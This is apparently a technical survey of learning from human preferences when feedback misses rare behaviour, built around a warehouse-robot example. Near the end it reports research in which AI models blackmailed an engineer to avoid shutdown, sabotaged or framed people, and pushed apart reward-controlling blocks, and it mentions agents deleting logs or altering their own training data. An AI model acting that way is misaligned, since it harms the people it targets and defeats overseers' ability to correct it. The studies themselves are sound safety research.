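The objection holds for preferences that nearly everyone shares. Suppose that users either don't mind the warehouse robot coming near ($w=0$) or mind a great deal ($w=10$). Route D beats route C on average only if fewer than 10% of users mind. A model that has learned from text that most people are wary of moving machinery can therefore choose C without any labels about nearness.

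Pretraining can also make the existing labels more informative, because some preferences tend to go together. Suppose half of all users have $w=10$. Suppose too that 80% of these users, but only 40% of the others, have the preference for quiet that the developer found in the comparisons. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this user has $w=10$ rises from 50% to

$$\frac{0.8\times0.5}{0.8\times0.5+0.4\times0.5}\approx 67\%$$

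But it stays at 67% no matter how many more runs the user compares. The labels can determine how much the user likes quiet, and pretraining can supply what that preference usually implies, but neither shows whether this user is an exception. Pretraining therefore helps most with common safety preferences and least with personal ones about comfort and style.

Even when a model has the relevant knowledge, the trained reward or policy may not use it. In the paraphrase experiment by Razin and colleagues, both kinds of reward came from the same pretrained models and the same labels, but only the ordinary reward model generalized to new wording. Ordinary reward models still lost some accuracy when the researchers paraphrased or translated answers from a general chat dataset, and they had no clear advantage when the models moved from chat to mathematics and code. The models built by Barzdukas and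 colleagues are a more extreme case, because they could answer the questions but had been trained to refuse.

Both sides have less evidence about agents that act over many steps. An agent's state includes web pages, error messages and other people's replies, so it can reach unfamiliar situations even if its behaviour hardly changes. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a situation unlike any in the labelled data, a run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of reaching one. When the long-running software agents described earlier took unsafe actions, they almost never acknowledged any risk, which suggests that general knowledge about danger doesn't reliably affect what agents do.

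The usual argument for letting a learner practise is that it can learn to recover from its own mistakes. Swamy and colleagues point out that this doesn't obviously apply to a model that can't delete what it has written. It does apply to an agent that can undo an edit or try another website. The later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* accordingly predicts a larger advantage for online training on multi-turn conversations, agent tasks and robotics, but its experiments cover only summaries.

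A developer can test whether pretraining has taught a model a preference that the human feedback doesn't cover. Before any preference training, the model predicts which of two unfamiliar runs a user would prefer, and the developer checks its predictions against a small number of real answers. The developer repeats the test after preference training. If the model does well both times, the missing labels may not matter for that preference. If it does well only before training, the training made knowledge the model already had less accessible, and more labels of the same kind could make the problem worse.

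## Collecting new feedback as the agent changes

The developer can keep collecting comparisons while the robot trains. The user compares some of the robot's runs, the developer retrains it, and the user can then judge new runs in which the robot does things it seldom did before. In the first warehouse log, only 5% of runs take route C. Once the robot has learned that this user likes quiet, most runs take C, and the user can start to say whether the robot brakes too hard or drives too close to the wall there.

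### How each round improves the next

Kim, Yun and colleagues, who proved the lower bound for offline learners, also prove that a learner can avoid it by running DPO in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of answers, a rater compares them, and the learner fits a new policy to the comparisons. A better policy generates answers closer to the target's, so the next comparisons contain more information about the target. The researchers call this the *coverage improvement principle*.

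Let $r$ be the distance between the current policy's weights and the target's, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within that distance. After one more round, the distance is at most about

$$r_{\text{new}}=\sqrt{\frac{C(r)}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of comparisons in the round divided by a factor that depends on the problem. In the worst case $C(r)$ is $e^{2r}$. Starting from $r=3$ with $m=100$, the bound falls to 2.0, then 0.75, 0.21 and 0.12. If the learner had collected all four rounds of comparisons from the initial policy, the bound would be 1.0. With $m=25$, the bound after one round is 4.0, which is worse than the starting distance, so nothing guarantees progress. Each batch has to be large enough for the coverage at the start, when coverage is worst.

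To get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target, an offline learner needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. The online learner needs the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ is the greatest possible starting distance and $C$ is the coefficient at that distance. Ignoring constants, if $R=10$, $C=22{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the offline learner needs 2.2 million comparisons and the online learner needs about 100,000.

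The theorem requires that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that the target's answers vary in every feature direction, and that coverage change fairly smoothly with distance. The most important condition here is that every policy, including the target, reweights the initial model's answers, so an answer that starts with probability zero stays at zero. The theorem therefore explains how route C can go from rare to common, but not how the robot could start taking route D.

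Kim, Yun and colleagues also tested the idea on a chat model with 8 billion parameters. Three passes of offline DPO over one set of answers raised its length-adjusted win rate on a standard benchmark from 32.0% to 41.3%. Three online rounds raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4%. The experiment shows the value of fresh answers, but it didn't test fresh human opinions because a reward model supplied the labels.

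They also propose a faster method, which draws half of each batch from a fixed mixture of prompts and answers chosen to be informative about every feature. In theory, it needs only two rounds, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on the initial policy's coverage. In the warehouse, such a mixture would have to include runs on D, because nearness to people doesn't vary on any other route.

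### Exploration bonuses

Collecting feedback repeatedly can also stall when good behaviour is possible but rare. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) constructs a problem with two possible answers, in which the initial model rarely gives the better one. The rater would approve of that answer but never sees it, so online DPO with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ can stay at least 1/8 short of the best score for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at $\beta=0.01$.

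Their algorithm, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde\tau_i)$$

Here the $\tilde\tau_i$ are answers sampled from the initial model, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. Minimising this term makes those answers less likely and shifts probability towards answers the initial model seldom gives, unless the comparisons count against them. This is *optimism*, the opposite of pessimism, because the learner treats untested behaviour as being as good as the data allow. The learner then either gets a high reward or is corrected by the next labels.

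The shortfall after $T$ comparisons shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}/T}$. The coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$, called *coverability*, compares policies with the best data distribution anyone could have collected, rather than with the initial model. If a warehouse log had equal numbers of runs on all four routes, every policy's density ratio would be at most 4, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 4. The ordinary coefficient, which uses the initial model, is a million for route D if the robot takes that route once in a million runs.

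Xie and colleagues describe XPO as exploring outside the initial model's support. But their proof assumes a finite limit on the ratio between any policy's probabilities and the initial model's, so XPO can reach behaviour the initial model almost never produces, such as a one-in-a-million route, but not behaviour to which it gives probability zero. The proof also requires each action to have a fixed result, as adding a word to a text does, so it doesn't apply to a robot whose wheels sometimes slip.

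It is less clear how much such bonuses help in practice. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that one bonus from earlier theory has no effect under a KL penalty. The bonus favours reward models that give high scores, but a reward model can raise every score by the same constant without changing any comparison or the resulting policy. XPO's version avoids this problem, but its measured effect was small. Over three rounds, it raised one trained model's win rate against its starting point from 78.4% to 79.7% and lowered another's from 73.1% to 72.4%. The bonuses that Li, Oh and Li designed reached 81.0% and 75.0% at best.

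The benefit was larger after training on mathematics problems that the starting model seldom solved. The share of test problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 56.9% to as much as 62.8%. Bonuses may therefore matter mainly when good answers are rare. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most bonuses are averages over the current policy's behaviour, which are hard to estimate from past data with limited coverage.

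Another approach is to choose more carefully which answers to collect feedback on. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers to each prompt from a model with 9 billion parameters and asked for feedback on the pair that 100 small reward networks disagreed about most. The method matched an offline method that used 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000, although a larger language model stood in for the human raters. But all 16 answers come from the current model, so an answer with a one-in-a-million chance would be among them for only about one prompt in 62,500.

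Disagreement can also guide what the agent does. In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) gave simulated robot arms a bonus for behaviour on which several reward models disagreed, and the arms needed less feedback and practice. In the warehouse, reward models with different nearness weights would disagree most about D, so this bonus would send the robot there. If all the models started with $w$ at zero, they would agree about D, and the bonus would give the robot no reason to try it.

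### Steering a robot beyond its usual behaviour

The closest test of repeated feedback on a competent agent is PrefPI, by Rho and colleagues, in which users want a trained robot to do something it practically never does. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy produces a batch of runs, for example 50.
2. The user picks the best of them, which the paper calls *top-m selection*.
3. The developer trains the policy in two modes. One imitates the picked runs, and the other imitates all the successful runs so far.
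4. A technique called *classifier-free guidance* combines the two modes into the next policy.

The user never gives a score, and the developer fits no reward model. If the user picks $m$ of $N$ runs, a run that the user likes more has at least as high a chance of selection as one they like less. The difference between the picked runs and the rest therefore points towards what the user wants. Guidance exaggerates that difference:

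$$p_w(\tau)\propto p(\tau)\left(\frac{p^+(\tau)}{p(\tau)}\right)^{w}$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of the current policy's runs, $p^+$ is the distribution of the picked runs, and $w$ is the guidance strength (unrelated to the nearness weight). Setting $w=0$ leaves the policy unchanged, and setting $w=1$ makes it imitate the picked runs. Rho and colleagues prove that, in this idealised form, increasing $w$ never lowers the user's average satisfaction.

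Suppose the robot lifts an object to an average height of 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the picked runs average 11 cm with the same spread. If both sets of heights follow a bell curve, the new average is 15 cm under guidance at $w=5$, the strength used in the experiments with large robot models. The old policy would have lifted an object at least that high about once in 3.5 million runs.

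As with the coverage theorem, this formula only changes how likely the policy is to do things it might already do. In practice, though, the robot can produce paths unlike any recorded one, because the developer applies guidance to its individual movements and the neural network generalises from the runs it has imitated.

A real robot arm was trained to pick up a cube and place it on a plate. After three rounds of 50 labelled runs, the cube's maximum height rose from 10.7 cm to 19.8 cm. Three more rounds added only 0.6 cm. In a separate test, 150 labelled runs cut the average time for the task from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. In a third test, the robot learned to throw the cube about 4.5 times as far. It still succeeded at the task more than 90% of the time in most rounds.

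Rho and colleagues also compared PrefPI with other methods in simulation, giving each the same number of labels. On three tasks that required unfamiliar behaviour, repeatedly imitating the picked runs barely changed the policy, so fresh feedback alone was evidently not enough. When the behaviour was already common, imitation worked about as well as PrefPI. Repeated DPO changed the policy, but less than PrefPI did. A method that learned a reward model and then used reinforcement learning beat PrefPI on one of the unfamiliar tasks and did worse on the other two. It used about twice as many robot runs as PrefPI.

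PrefPI lost on one task, taking a wider detour before lifting an object, where its success rate fell to about 30%. The initial policy's detours hardly varied, averaging 1.90 cm over 250 runs with a standard deviation of 0.022 cm. If they followed a bell curve, the widest 40% would average only about 0.02 cm more than the overall average, so guidance would have little difference to amplify. A person watching the runs couldn't see a difference that small.

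To test whether variety was the cause, Rho and colleagues trained two starting policies on demonstrations in which a robot carried a bowl at an average height of 15 cm. The heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm in one set and from 14 to 16 cm in the other. Steering raised the carrying height to about 24 cm with over 85% success for the policy trained on the wider range, but only to about 20 cm for the other, with success falling to roughly 50%. If an agent has settled into a single way of doing its job, an earlier, less consistent version might therefore be a better starting point for steering.

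The preferences in these tests were also easy to follow step by step. In the simulated lifting task, the researchers ranked successful runs by measured height, so there were no rating errors, and a slightly higher lift always counted as slightly better.

### Preferences with no gradual path

Repeated feedback may never satisfy the user who wants crates against the right wall of the loading bay instead of the left. Suppose a crate in the middle blocks the lorries, which is worse than having it against either wall. Runs that leave the crate slightly further right than usual then get worse labels, so each round of feedback pushes the robot back to the left. To get a better label, the robot would have to shift its placement across the whole bay in one jump, which won't happen if its placements vary by only a few centimetres.

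In other tasks, the small steps all earn the same label. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a series of rooms and collect keys while avoiding traps. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps. Ibarz and colleagues found that in games like this one, human feedback created "reward pits", which trapped agents in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

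Demonstrations gave those agents more consistent guidance. A single demonstration can be enough if each practice run starts from a point along it, because the agent then only has to discover the next stretch. The developer could do something similar in the loading bay by starting some runs with the robot near the right wall, and the user could then compare those placements with the usual ones. But the developer would need a reason to try this, so someone has to suspect that the right wall is worth trying.

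Training several different agents at once reduces the need for such a suspicion. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) found in *PB²* that single-agent methods can get stuck on behaviour that satisfies only a few of a person's preferences. A varied population covered more possibilities and produced pairs that were easier to tell apart, which helped when raters made mistakes on similar runs. The user can pick an agent that favours the right wall without ever approving of a crate in the middle, provided the population contains such an agent.

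### Repeated feedback on the four routes

If the robot never takes route D, collecting more feedback won't by itself make it start. As the robot shifts from route A towards route C, the user still compares only A, B and C, so the nearness weight $w$ stays unknown.

Now suppose the robot takes D once in a million runs. The developer's fitted model still has $w=0$, and each round retrains the robot with a KL penalty of strength 1 relative to the previous round's policy. $k$ rounds give the same result as one round with a penalty of strength $1/k$. The robot therefore takes D on 0.3% of runs after five rounds and on 31% after ten. With 1,000 runs per round, the user will probably see D for the first time after the fourth retraining.

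At that point, as with the probe policy, a few comparisons labeled by the user are enough to tell $w=0$ from $w=10$, and the robot can then settle on D or drop it. But the robot had to drive past people to produce those comparisons, and it did so because of a guess about $w$ that no label yet supported.

D might be worth as little as −13 or as much as −3, so a pessimistic learner would never take it, while an optimistic one would try it immediately. Unless people can judge D without a real trip, the developer must either have the agent take D or go without knowing what the user thinks of it.

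For safety, some methods restrict which policies they search. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, first imitate an expert's demonstrations and then ask for comparisons only between policies close to the imitation. The permitted distance shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. This restriction makes sense if the expert already behaves as well as possible, as they assume, but the speed-trained robot does not behave as well as possible for this user. Applied to the robot's log, the method would keep it off D, and with enough recordings would also rule out always taking C.

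*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates exploration from feedback by having the agent collect varied runs before people judge any of them. This saves the user's time and lets the developer choose when and where to explore. Exploration is still risky if the runs have to include people.

### Mistakes that later feedback can correct

Suppose half of all users have $w=0$ and half have $w=10$, and five trial trips on D are enough to tell them apart. For a user with $w=10$, the trial loses 45 points compared with taking C. For a user with $w=0$, D gains a point on every run from then on. On average, the trial produces a net gain if the robot will make more than 45 deliveries. This calculation assumes that −13 is the worst that can happen on D. If the robot injures someone on its first trip, the user's later feedback can't undo the injury.

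A situation is *low-stakes* if no small set of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. In such situations, repeated feedback largely solves the problem of missing data, provided that people can judge the behaviour correctly. When the agent meets something new, it behaves badly for a while, but people label that behaviour and the agent improves before it does much harm.

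This condition can be made more precise. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can cost, $k$ the number of decisions the agent makes before new labels take effect, and $T$ the total number of decisions. A reasonable goal for repeated training is a total loss, compared with an agent that behaves as people want, of the order of

$$\rho k\sqrt T$$

The average loss per decision then shrinks as $T$ grows. Such bounds are proven for convex losses, where training can't get stuck, but for neural networks the bound is only plausible. The bound is also useful only if $\rho k$ is small compared with the total at stake.

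The delay $k$ is easy to underestimate. A robot that makes 50 trips a day and is retrained weekly makes 350 trips before a correction arrives. A fleet of 100 such robots makes 35,000. Leaving a crate on the wrong side of the bay 350 times is a nuisance, but doing it 35,000 times might lose the company a customer. Faster labelling helps with mistakes like these, but not with a serious collision, where a single decision already does too much harm.

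Some mistakes are irreversible because they interfere with the feedback. If a software agent deletes the logs that people were going to judge, or alters its own training data, later rounds of feedback may not correct the mistake. Harm can also build up through many decisions that are each low-stakes, if people don't understand what the agent is doing. For example, an agent might add a little confusing code every day until nobody can maintain the program. More frequent comparisons won't prevent this if raters approve each change.

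A developer can sometimes make a trial less dangerous. For example, the robot could take D at walking pace, with someone beside it holding a stop button. But the user would then be judging a slow, supervised robot, and might feel quite differently about one that comes past alone at full speed.

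## Asking people about behaviour that has not occurred

A user can object to a robot squeezing past people without having seen one do it. Developers can therefore use a *hypothetical query*, a question about behaviour that someone has made up and no agent has carried out. Leike and colleagues argue that developers will need such questions because feedback on an agent's own behaviour always comes after the event. Some events, such as a cooking robot using a poisonous ingredient, are too harmful to learn from afterwards.

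The answers help only if the agent considers the behaviour before acting. An agent that plans with a model of its environment does this by predicting where several courses of action would lead, scoring each with the reward model and carrying out the one that scores highest. The scores for actions it never takes therefore still affect what it does, so a user's disapproval of a simulated collision can keep the agent from causing a real one.

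Leike and colleagues also thought that generated scenes of unfamiliar situations might leave out important details or make no sense to people, so they suggested that asking in words might be more practical. Researchers have tried methods ranging from choosing better pairs of existing recordings to writing down principles, which requires no recordings.

### Choosing better pairs from the recordings

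The method in *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains several reward models on the labels collected so far. For each one it also trains a value function $V$, which estimates how much reward is still to come. It then asks the user about the two recordings $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ that maximise

$$\big|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\big|$$

where $i$ and $j$ are two of the models. This quantity is large when one model strongly favours the first recording and the other strongly favours the second. Comparing values instead of rewards avoids wasting questions on parts of the environment that no good policy would visit.

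In the warehouse, a run is a single choice, so its value is its reward. Suppose one model has a nearness weight $w$ of 0 and another has $w=10$. They agree on routes A, B and C, so the formula gives zero for every pair in the log. For C and D it gives 10. The method would select a question about D at once if the log contained a run on it, but it chooses only from recordings.

Where the recordings do contain the relevant behaviour, the number of comparisons needed can fall sharply. With ten comparisons per task, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks. The next best method averaged 57.0, and one that selected the pairs on which its reward models disagreed most averaged 30.4. Some of these scores are weak evidence that the preferences helped, though. On a pushing task, an agent trained with every reward set to zero scored 57.5, against 59.1 for OPRIDE. On a sweeping task, the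 zero-reward agent scored 29.0 and OPRIDE scored 78.5, so the ten comparisons clearly mattered there.

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on the shortfall from the best policy. One term in the bound shrinks as people answer more questions, and another depends on how well the recordings cover the best policy. Better questions reduce only the first term. The proof is for a slightly different method, which draws new runs from two promising policies instead of picking pairs from the recordings.

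### Comparing simulated runs

Sim-OPRL, the method in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024), asks people about new runs rather than recorded ones. It first uses the recordings to learn a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then finds the policies that would be best under some reward function consistent with the answers so far, picks the two whose runs the reward models disagree about most, and simulates a run of each for the user to compare.

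Asking about behaviour that has not occurred can remove a blind spot when every step of a run appears somewhere in the log but the whole run does not. In the earlier doorway example, no recorded trip was silent at both doorways or had a beep at both. A learned model can simulate both kinds of trip. The user who likes silence would pick the silent trip 88% of the time and the user who likes beeps would pick it 12% of the time, so a few answers would tell them apart.

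The theory matches this example. When people compare recorded runs, the bound on the shortfall contains two coverage coefficients, one for the reward and one for the model of the environment. When they compare simulated runs, only the coefficient for the environment model remains.

The number of comparisons needed to come within 20 points of the best policy, on a scale of 100, fell in all five test environments. Three of them were:

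| Environment | Most uncertain recorded pairs | Simulated runs | Runs in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Two-legged running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Treatment of simulated sepsis patients | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The last column comes from a method that could act in the real environment and learn from it. Doing that with sepsis patients would be dangerous. Another advantage of simulated runs is that clinicians can judge them without seeing real patients' records.

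Sim-OPRL is designed to avoid anything the recordings don't cover. It uses optimistic reward estimates to find behaviour that might be good and asks people about it. Its estimates of the environment are pessimistic, which steers it away from behaviour whose results it can't predict. When Pace and colleagues removed this pessimism, performance fell in a small test environment. In the warehouse, the same pessimism would rule out D, because the log doesn't show what happens after the turn.

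A poor model of the environment also makes each answer less useful. If a developer will accept a shortfall of $\varepsilon$, and errors in the model alone cause a shortfall of $\varepsilon_T$, the number of comparisons needed grows as $1/(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_T)^2$. With $\varepsilon=20$, a model with $\varepsilon_T=10$ requires four times as many comparisons as a perfect one, and a model with $\varepsilon_T=15$ requires sixteen times as many.

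Pace and colleagues also varied how good the recorded policy was. Their method needed the fewest comparisons when the recordings were close to optimal. When the recordings were fully optimal, they had too little variety, which made the reward hard to learn. A highly trained agent's log has the same drawback.

### Constructing behaviour to ask about

Reddy and colleagues used a trolley example to show that two moral views can agree on every common case. They built a method called ReQueST to find the uncommon ones. It searches directly for a sequence of states and actions worth asking about, rather than simulating a policy and waiting for something interesting to happen. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. After each batch of labels, ReQueST retrains several reward models and searches again.

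The search has four aims, each producing its own query:

- **Uncertain:** behaviour on which the reward models disagree, because a label there is likely to change them.
- **High predicted reward:** behaviour the models rate as excellent, so that the user can point out what they overrate.
- **Low predicted reward:** behaviour the models rate as terrible, which adds examples of danger that an agent would rarely produce.
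- **Novel:** behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled, whatever its predicted reward. This helps early on, when the models' estimates of their own uncertainty are poor.

Having several aims matters in the warehouse. The first aim misses D if every fitted model starts with $w=0$, as does an exploration bonus based on disagreement. The second aim leads to D because −3 is the highest reward available. The fourth could help the user who wants crates against the right wall of the loading bay, because a constructed scene can start with the crate already there.

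Left to itself, such a search might produce nonsense, such as a robot that jumps through a wall. ReQueST therefore maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),\qquad p(\tau)\propto p(s_0)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $J$ measures one of the four aims and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty for unrealistic behaviour. The probability $p(\tau)$ leaves out the policy's probability of choosing each action. The penalty therefore discourages impossible movements but not unusual decisions. A trip down D costs nothing extra merely because the robot never chooses D, whereas the KL penalty used in ordinary training would rule it out.

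Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users on a navigation task in which the agent had to reach a goal region in a square and avoid a trap. The agent started in the bottom left corner during training, far from the trap, and in the top right corner during the test, close to it. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state as unsafe, although the agent had visited none of them, and the final agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods collected feedback only on behaviour in the training environment. Their reward models detected no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

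The queries also corrected the reward model's error about the goal. Early demonstrations moved up and to the right to reach the goal, and the reward model extrapolated from them, predicting even higher reward further in that direction. The high-reward queries therefore landed in the top right corner, where the simulated user labelled them neutral.

This experiment shows clearly why hypothetical queries can help, but it left out the hardest part. The researchers wrote the model of the environment by hand, set the realism penalty to zero and let each query place the agent anywhere in the square in a single step. They describe the task as a sanity check. When they tested the reward models from the same starting point as in training, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods and sometimes worse, because questions about remote situations left fewer labels for familiar ones.

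A car-racing game was a harder test because ReQueST had to learn a model that predicted images. The first queries were incomprehensible even with a strong realism penalty. Reddy and colleagues made them readable by starting each one from a real image and allowing only the movements that the model predicted. With these restrictions, ReQueST still beat the comparison methods. Removing the low-reward queries reduced its performance most, because the car seldom left the road unless ReQueST searched for such cases.

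### Real people and a learned 3D world

The environment model for the car-racing game was trained on random driving, which may itself be unsafe. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) used careful human exploration instead of random driving, and people instead of simulated users. Their agent had a first-person view of a 3D arena and had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version of the task, it could fall off the edge of the arena. In another, it had to avoid touching two blocks that controlled its reward signal.

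Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring, instructed to see as much as possible and stay safe. The researchers trained a model on the recordings and used it to generate short clips. One contractor then spent 10 hours drawing a curve under 700 clips to show how well the agent was doing at each moment, giving the lowest score whenever it came too close to an edge or a block. The first 500 clips showed random movements. For the other 200, the researchers searched for behaviour that the reward model rated very high or very low.

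In the version with edges, training the ReQueST agent involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, which involved more than 900 even in its best case. Contractors caused all of ReQueST's training falls by mistake while exploring, before the agent had acted. The ReQueST agent collected two apples on average, while the ordinary agent eventually collected all three. In the version with blocks, the ordinary agent learned to push the blocks apart to raise its reward and barely collected anything.

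Rahtz and colleagues then deleted every recording that contained a violation, retrained the model of the environment and collected new feedback. The agent was about as safe as before. It could learn to avoid the edge without any recording of a fall because the contractors had often gone close to the edge without falling, and people had disapproved of getting close.

That approach needs slightly unsafe states to learn from, and some tasks have none. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the cup is safe until the gripper opens. They suggest practising with plastic cups, which works if the model correctly predicts that porcelain falls in the same way and the user explains that dropping porcelain is worse.

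The contractors' role also changes where coverage has to come from. The speed-trained robot's log doesn't include D, but a person could steer the robot down that route while the building is empty. A model trained on those recordings could then depict the route, but it would need other data to learn how people walk, stop and react when a robot approaches.

### The simulator's own gaps

Learning about behaviour from a simulator therefore moves part of the coverage problem into the simulator. This is often worthwhile, because one model of a building can serve every user who moves in, and its training data can come from people, other robots or past accidents. Footage of a crossing robot is useful even if nobody has given feedback on it. But the model can only extrapolate to situations missing from its training data.

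Rahtz and colleagues saw several kinds of error in the model's simulated clips. Apples flickered in and out of view, long clips sometimes dissolved into a jumble of colours, and blocks appeared in arbitrary places if none were visible in the first frame. The contractor had instructions to give a neutral score of zero when a clip was too blurry to follow. That is sensible for one bad clip, but simulations may well be blurriest where there is the least data. If so, the least familiar situations get neutral labels, and a planner could treat them as harmless.

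A developer could not have used the learned models in this study to catch such errors by watching the finished agent in simulation before release, because the models neither stayed coherent for a whole episode nor matched the real arena closely enough. Rahtz and colleagues chose the settings of their reward models by trying the resulting agents in the real arena, and they acknowledge that a developer working outside a game couldn't do so. Video models have improved greatly since 2022, which should help with blurred apples. But they may still predict the wrong outcome, and a convincing clip of it could mislead a user more than a blurred one.

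People may also misjudge an accurate clip, because watching on a screen as a robot passes a stranger is different from feeling one brush past in a narrow aisle. Suppose a user whose true $w$ is 10 watches simulated trips and reacts as if $w$ were 0.5. They will prefer D to C in about 62% of comparisons. After 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of that figure is 1.5 percentage points, and the developer sends the robot down D, where each real trip gives the user a reward of −13.

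In one respect, misleading labels are worse than none. A pessimistic learner with no labels about D would avoid the route, but 1,000 misleading labels lead it to rule out the true value of $w$. Developers using simulated comparisons should therefore allow for a systematic difference between simulated and real judgements, as well as random variation in the answers.

Some behaviour is too complicated to judge from a clip. Reddy and colleagues mention running a public transport system and planning a long course of drug treatment, where nobody can tell from a simulated week whether the plan is good. Rahtz and colleagues add that future systems might tamper with their own feedback in ways that people wouldn't recognise. Raters would then need help to understand what they were seeing.

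### Putting preferences into words

The user could skip the simulator and say, "Don't drive past people." The developer could then block route D. Leike and colleagues note that blocking an action can be more reliable than penalising it, since a large enough later reward can outweigh a penalty. But someone has to know in advance which actions to block.

They also suggest splitting an agent into one part that writes a plan and another that carries it out once a person approves. The warehouse robot might propose to "take D, passing the packing tables", and the user could refuse. Because the plan states the route, the user doesn't have to think to ask about it. But if the plan says only "take D", a user who doesn't know where D goes may approve it.

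Developers of language models can also train on written explanations of what they want. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show how this can settle a question that examples of behaviour leave open. They trained two copies of a small model on identical conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Those preferences fit either a taste for affordable things or a taste for American things. Before this training, they had trained one copy on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by American culture.

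The first copy later preferred affordable art, transport and clothes, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. The conversations left these preferences open, and the documents determined which ones each copy adopted. An incorrect explanation could therefore spread as effectively as a correct one, because nothing in the conversations would contradict it.

Li and colleagues then tested the method on a safety problem, using fictional situations where an AI agent working for a company could avoid replacement through an unethical act such as leaking data. The training conversations were all simple ones. Training first on documents about the intended principles and then on conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, left the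 rates at 48% and 14%. With much more of that conversation data, however, the second model's rate fell almost as low without the documents.

### Which written training carries over

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of failure in Anthropic's Claude language models. In a fictional dilemma, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that this happened mainly because safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, with almost no cases in which the model used tools to act. In situations outside that training, the model fell back on what it had learned from general text, including stories about badly behaved AIs.

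They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved across three dilemmas, involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
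| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last kind of training is the most relevant to missing feedback, because the model gives advice and never has to act. This training matched the best direct training with about 1/28 as much text. It also produced the best overall result on a broader automated audit, whereas direct training on similar dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour on such audits. A developer who looked only at results on the dilemmas could easily have concluded that direct training had solved the problem.

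The content of the advice mattered too. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, which describes itself as a detailed account of the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026, *Claude's Constitution*). Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training.

In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of unused tools to ordinary safety conversations also helped a little, perhaps because this made them more like the situations in which the model acts.

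Released models also suggest that direct training has narrow effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas similar to those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first released model trained with the more successful methods. Other improvements to training may explain some of that difference.

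Kutasov and colleagues caution that they experimented mainly on small and medium-sized models and that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. The safest reading is that explanations generalise better than examples alone, and that a developer still has to test how far they do.

These experiments also concern blackmail and sabotage, which nearly everyone opposes. Like pretraining, written principles help less with personal preferences, such as whether a particular user minds a robot passing close by. The user can state such a preference, but a short statement may not be precise enough. Someone with $w=0.5$ and someone with $w=10$ could both truthfully say "I don't like robots near me", but only the first is still better off with D.

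### What each method has to assume

| Method | Can it settle the preference about D? | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing recorded pairs | No | The recordings already contain the behaviour that matters |
| Simulating plausible policies | Only if the recordings cover each step of the trip | The learned model predicts those steps well, and people judge simulated runs as they would real ones |
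| Constructing behaviour | Yes, if the model can depict the trip | The model is right about situations the agent hasn't met, and people can recognise what is wrong with them |
| Using words | Yes, if someone raises the question | The words are precise enough to settle the choice, and the agent applies them in new situations |

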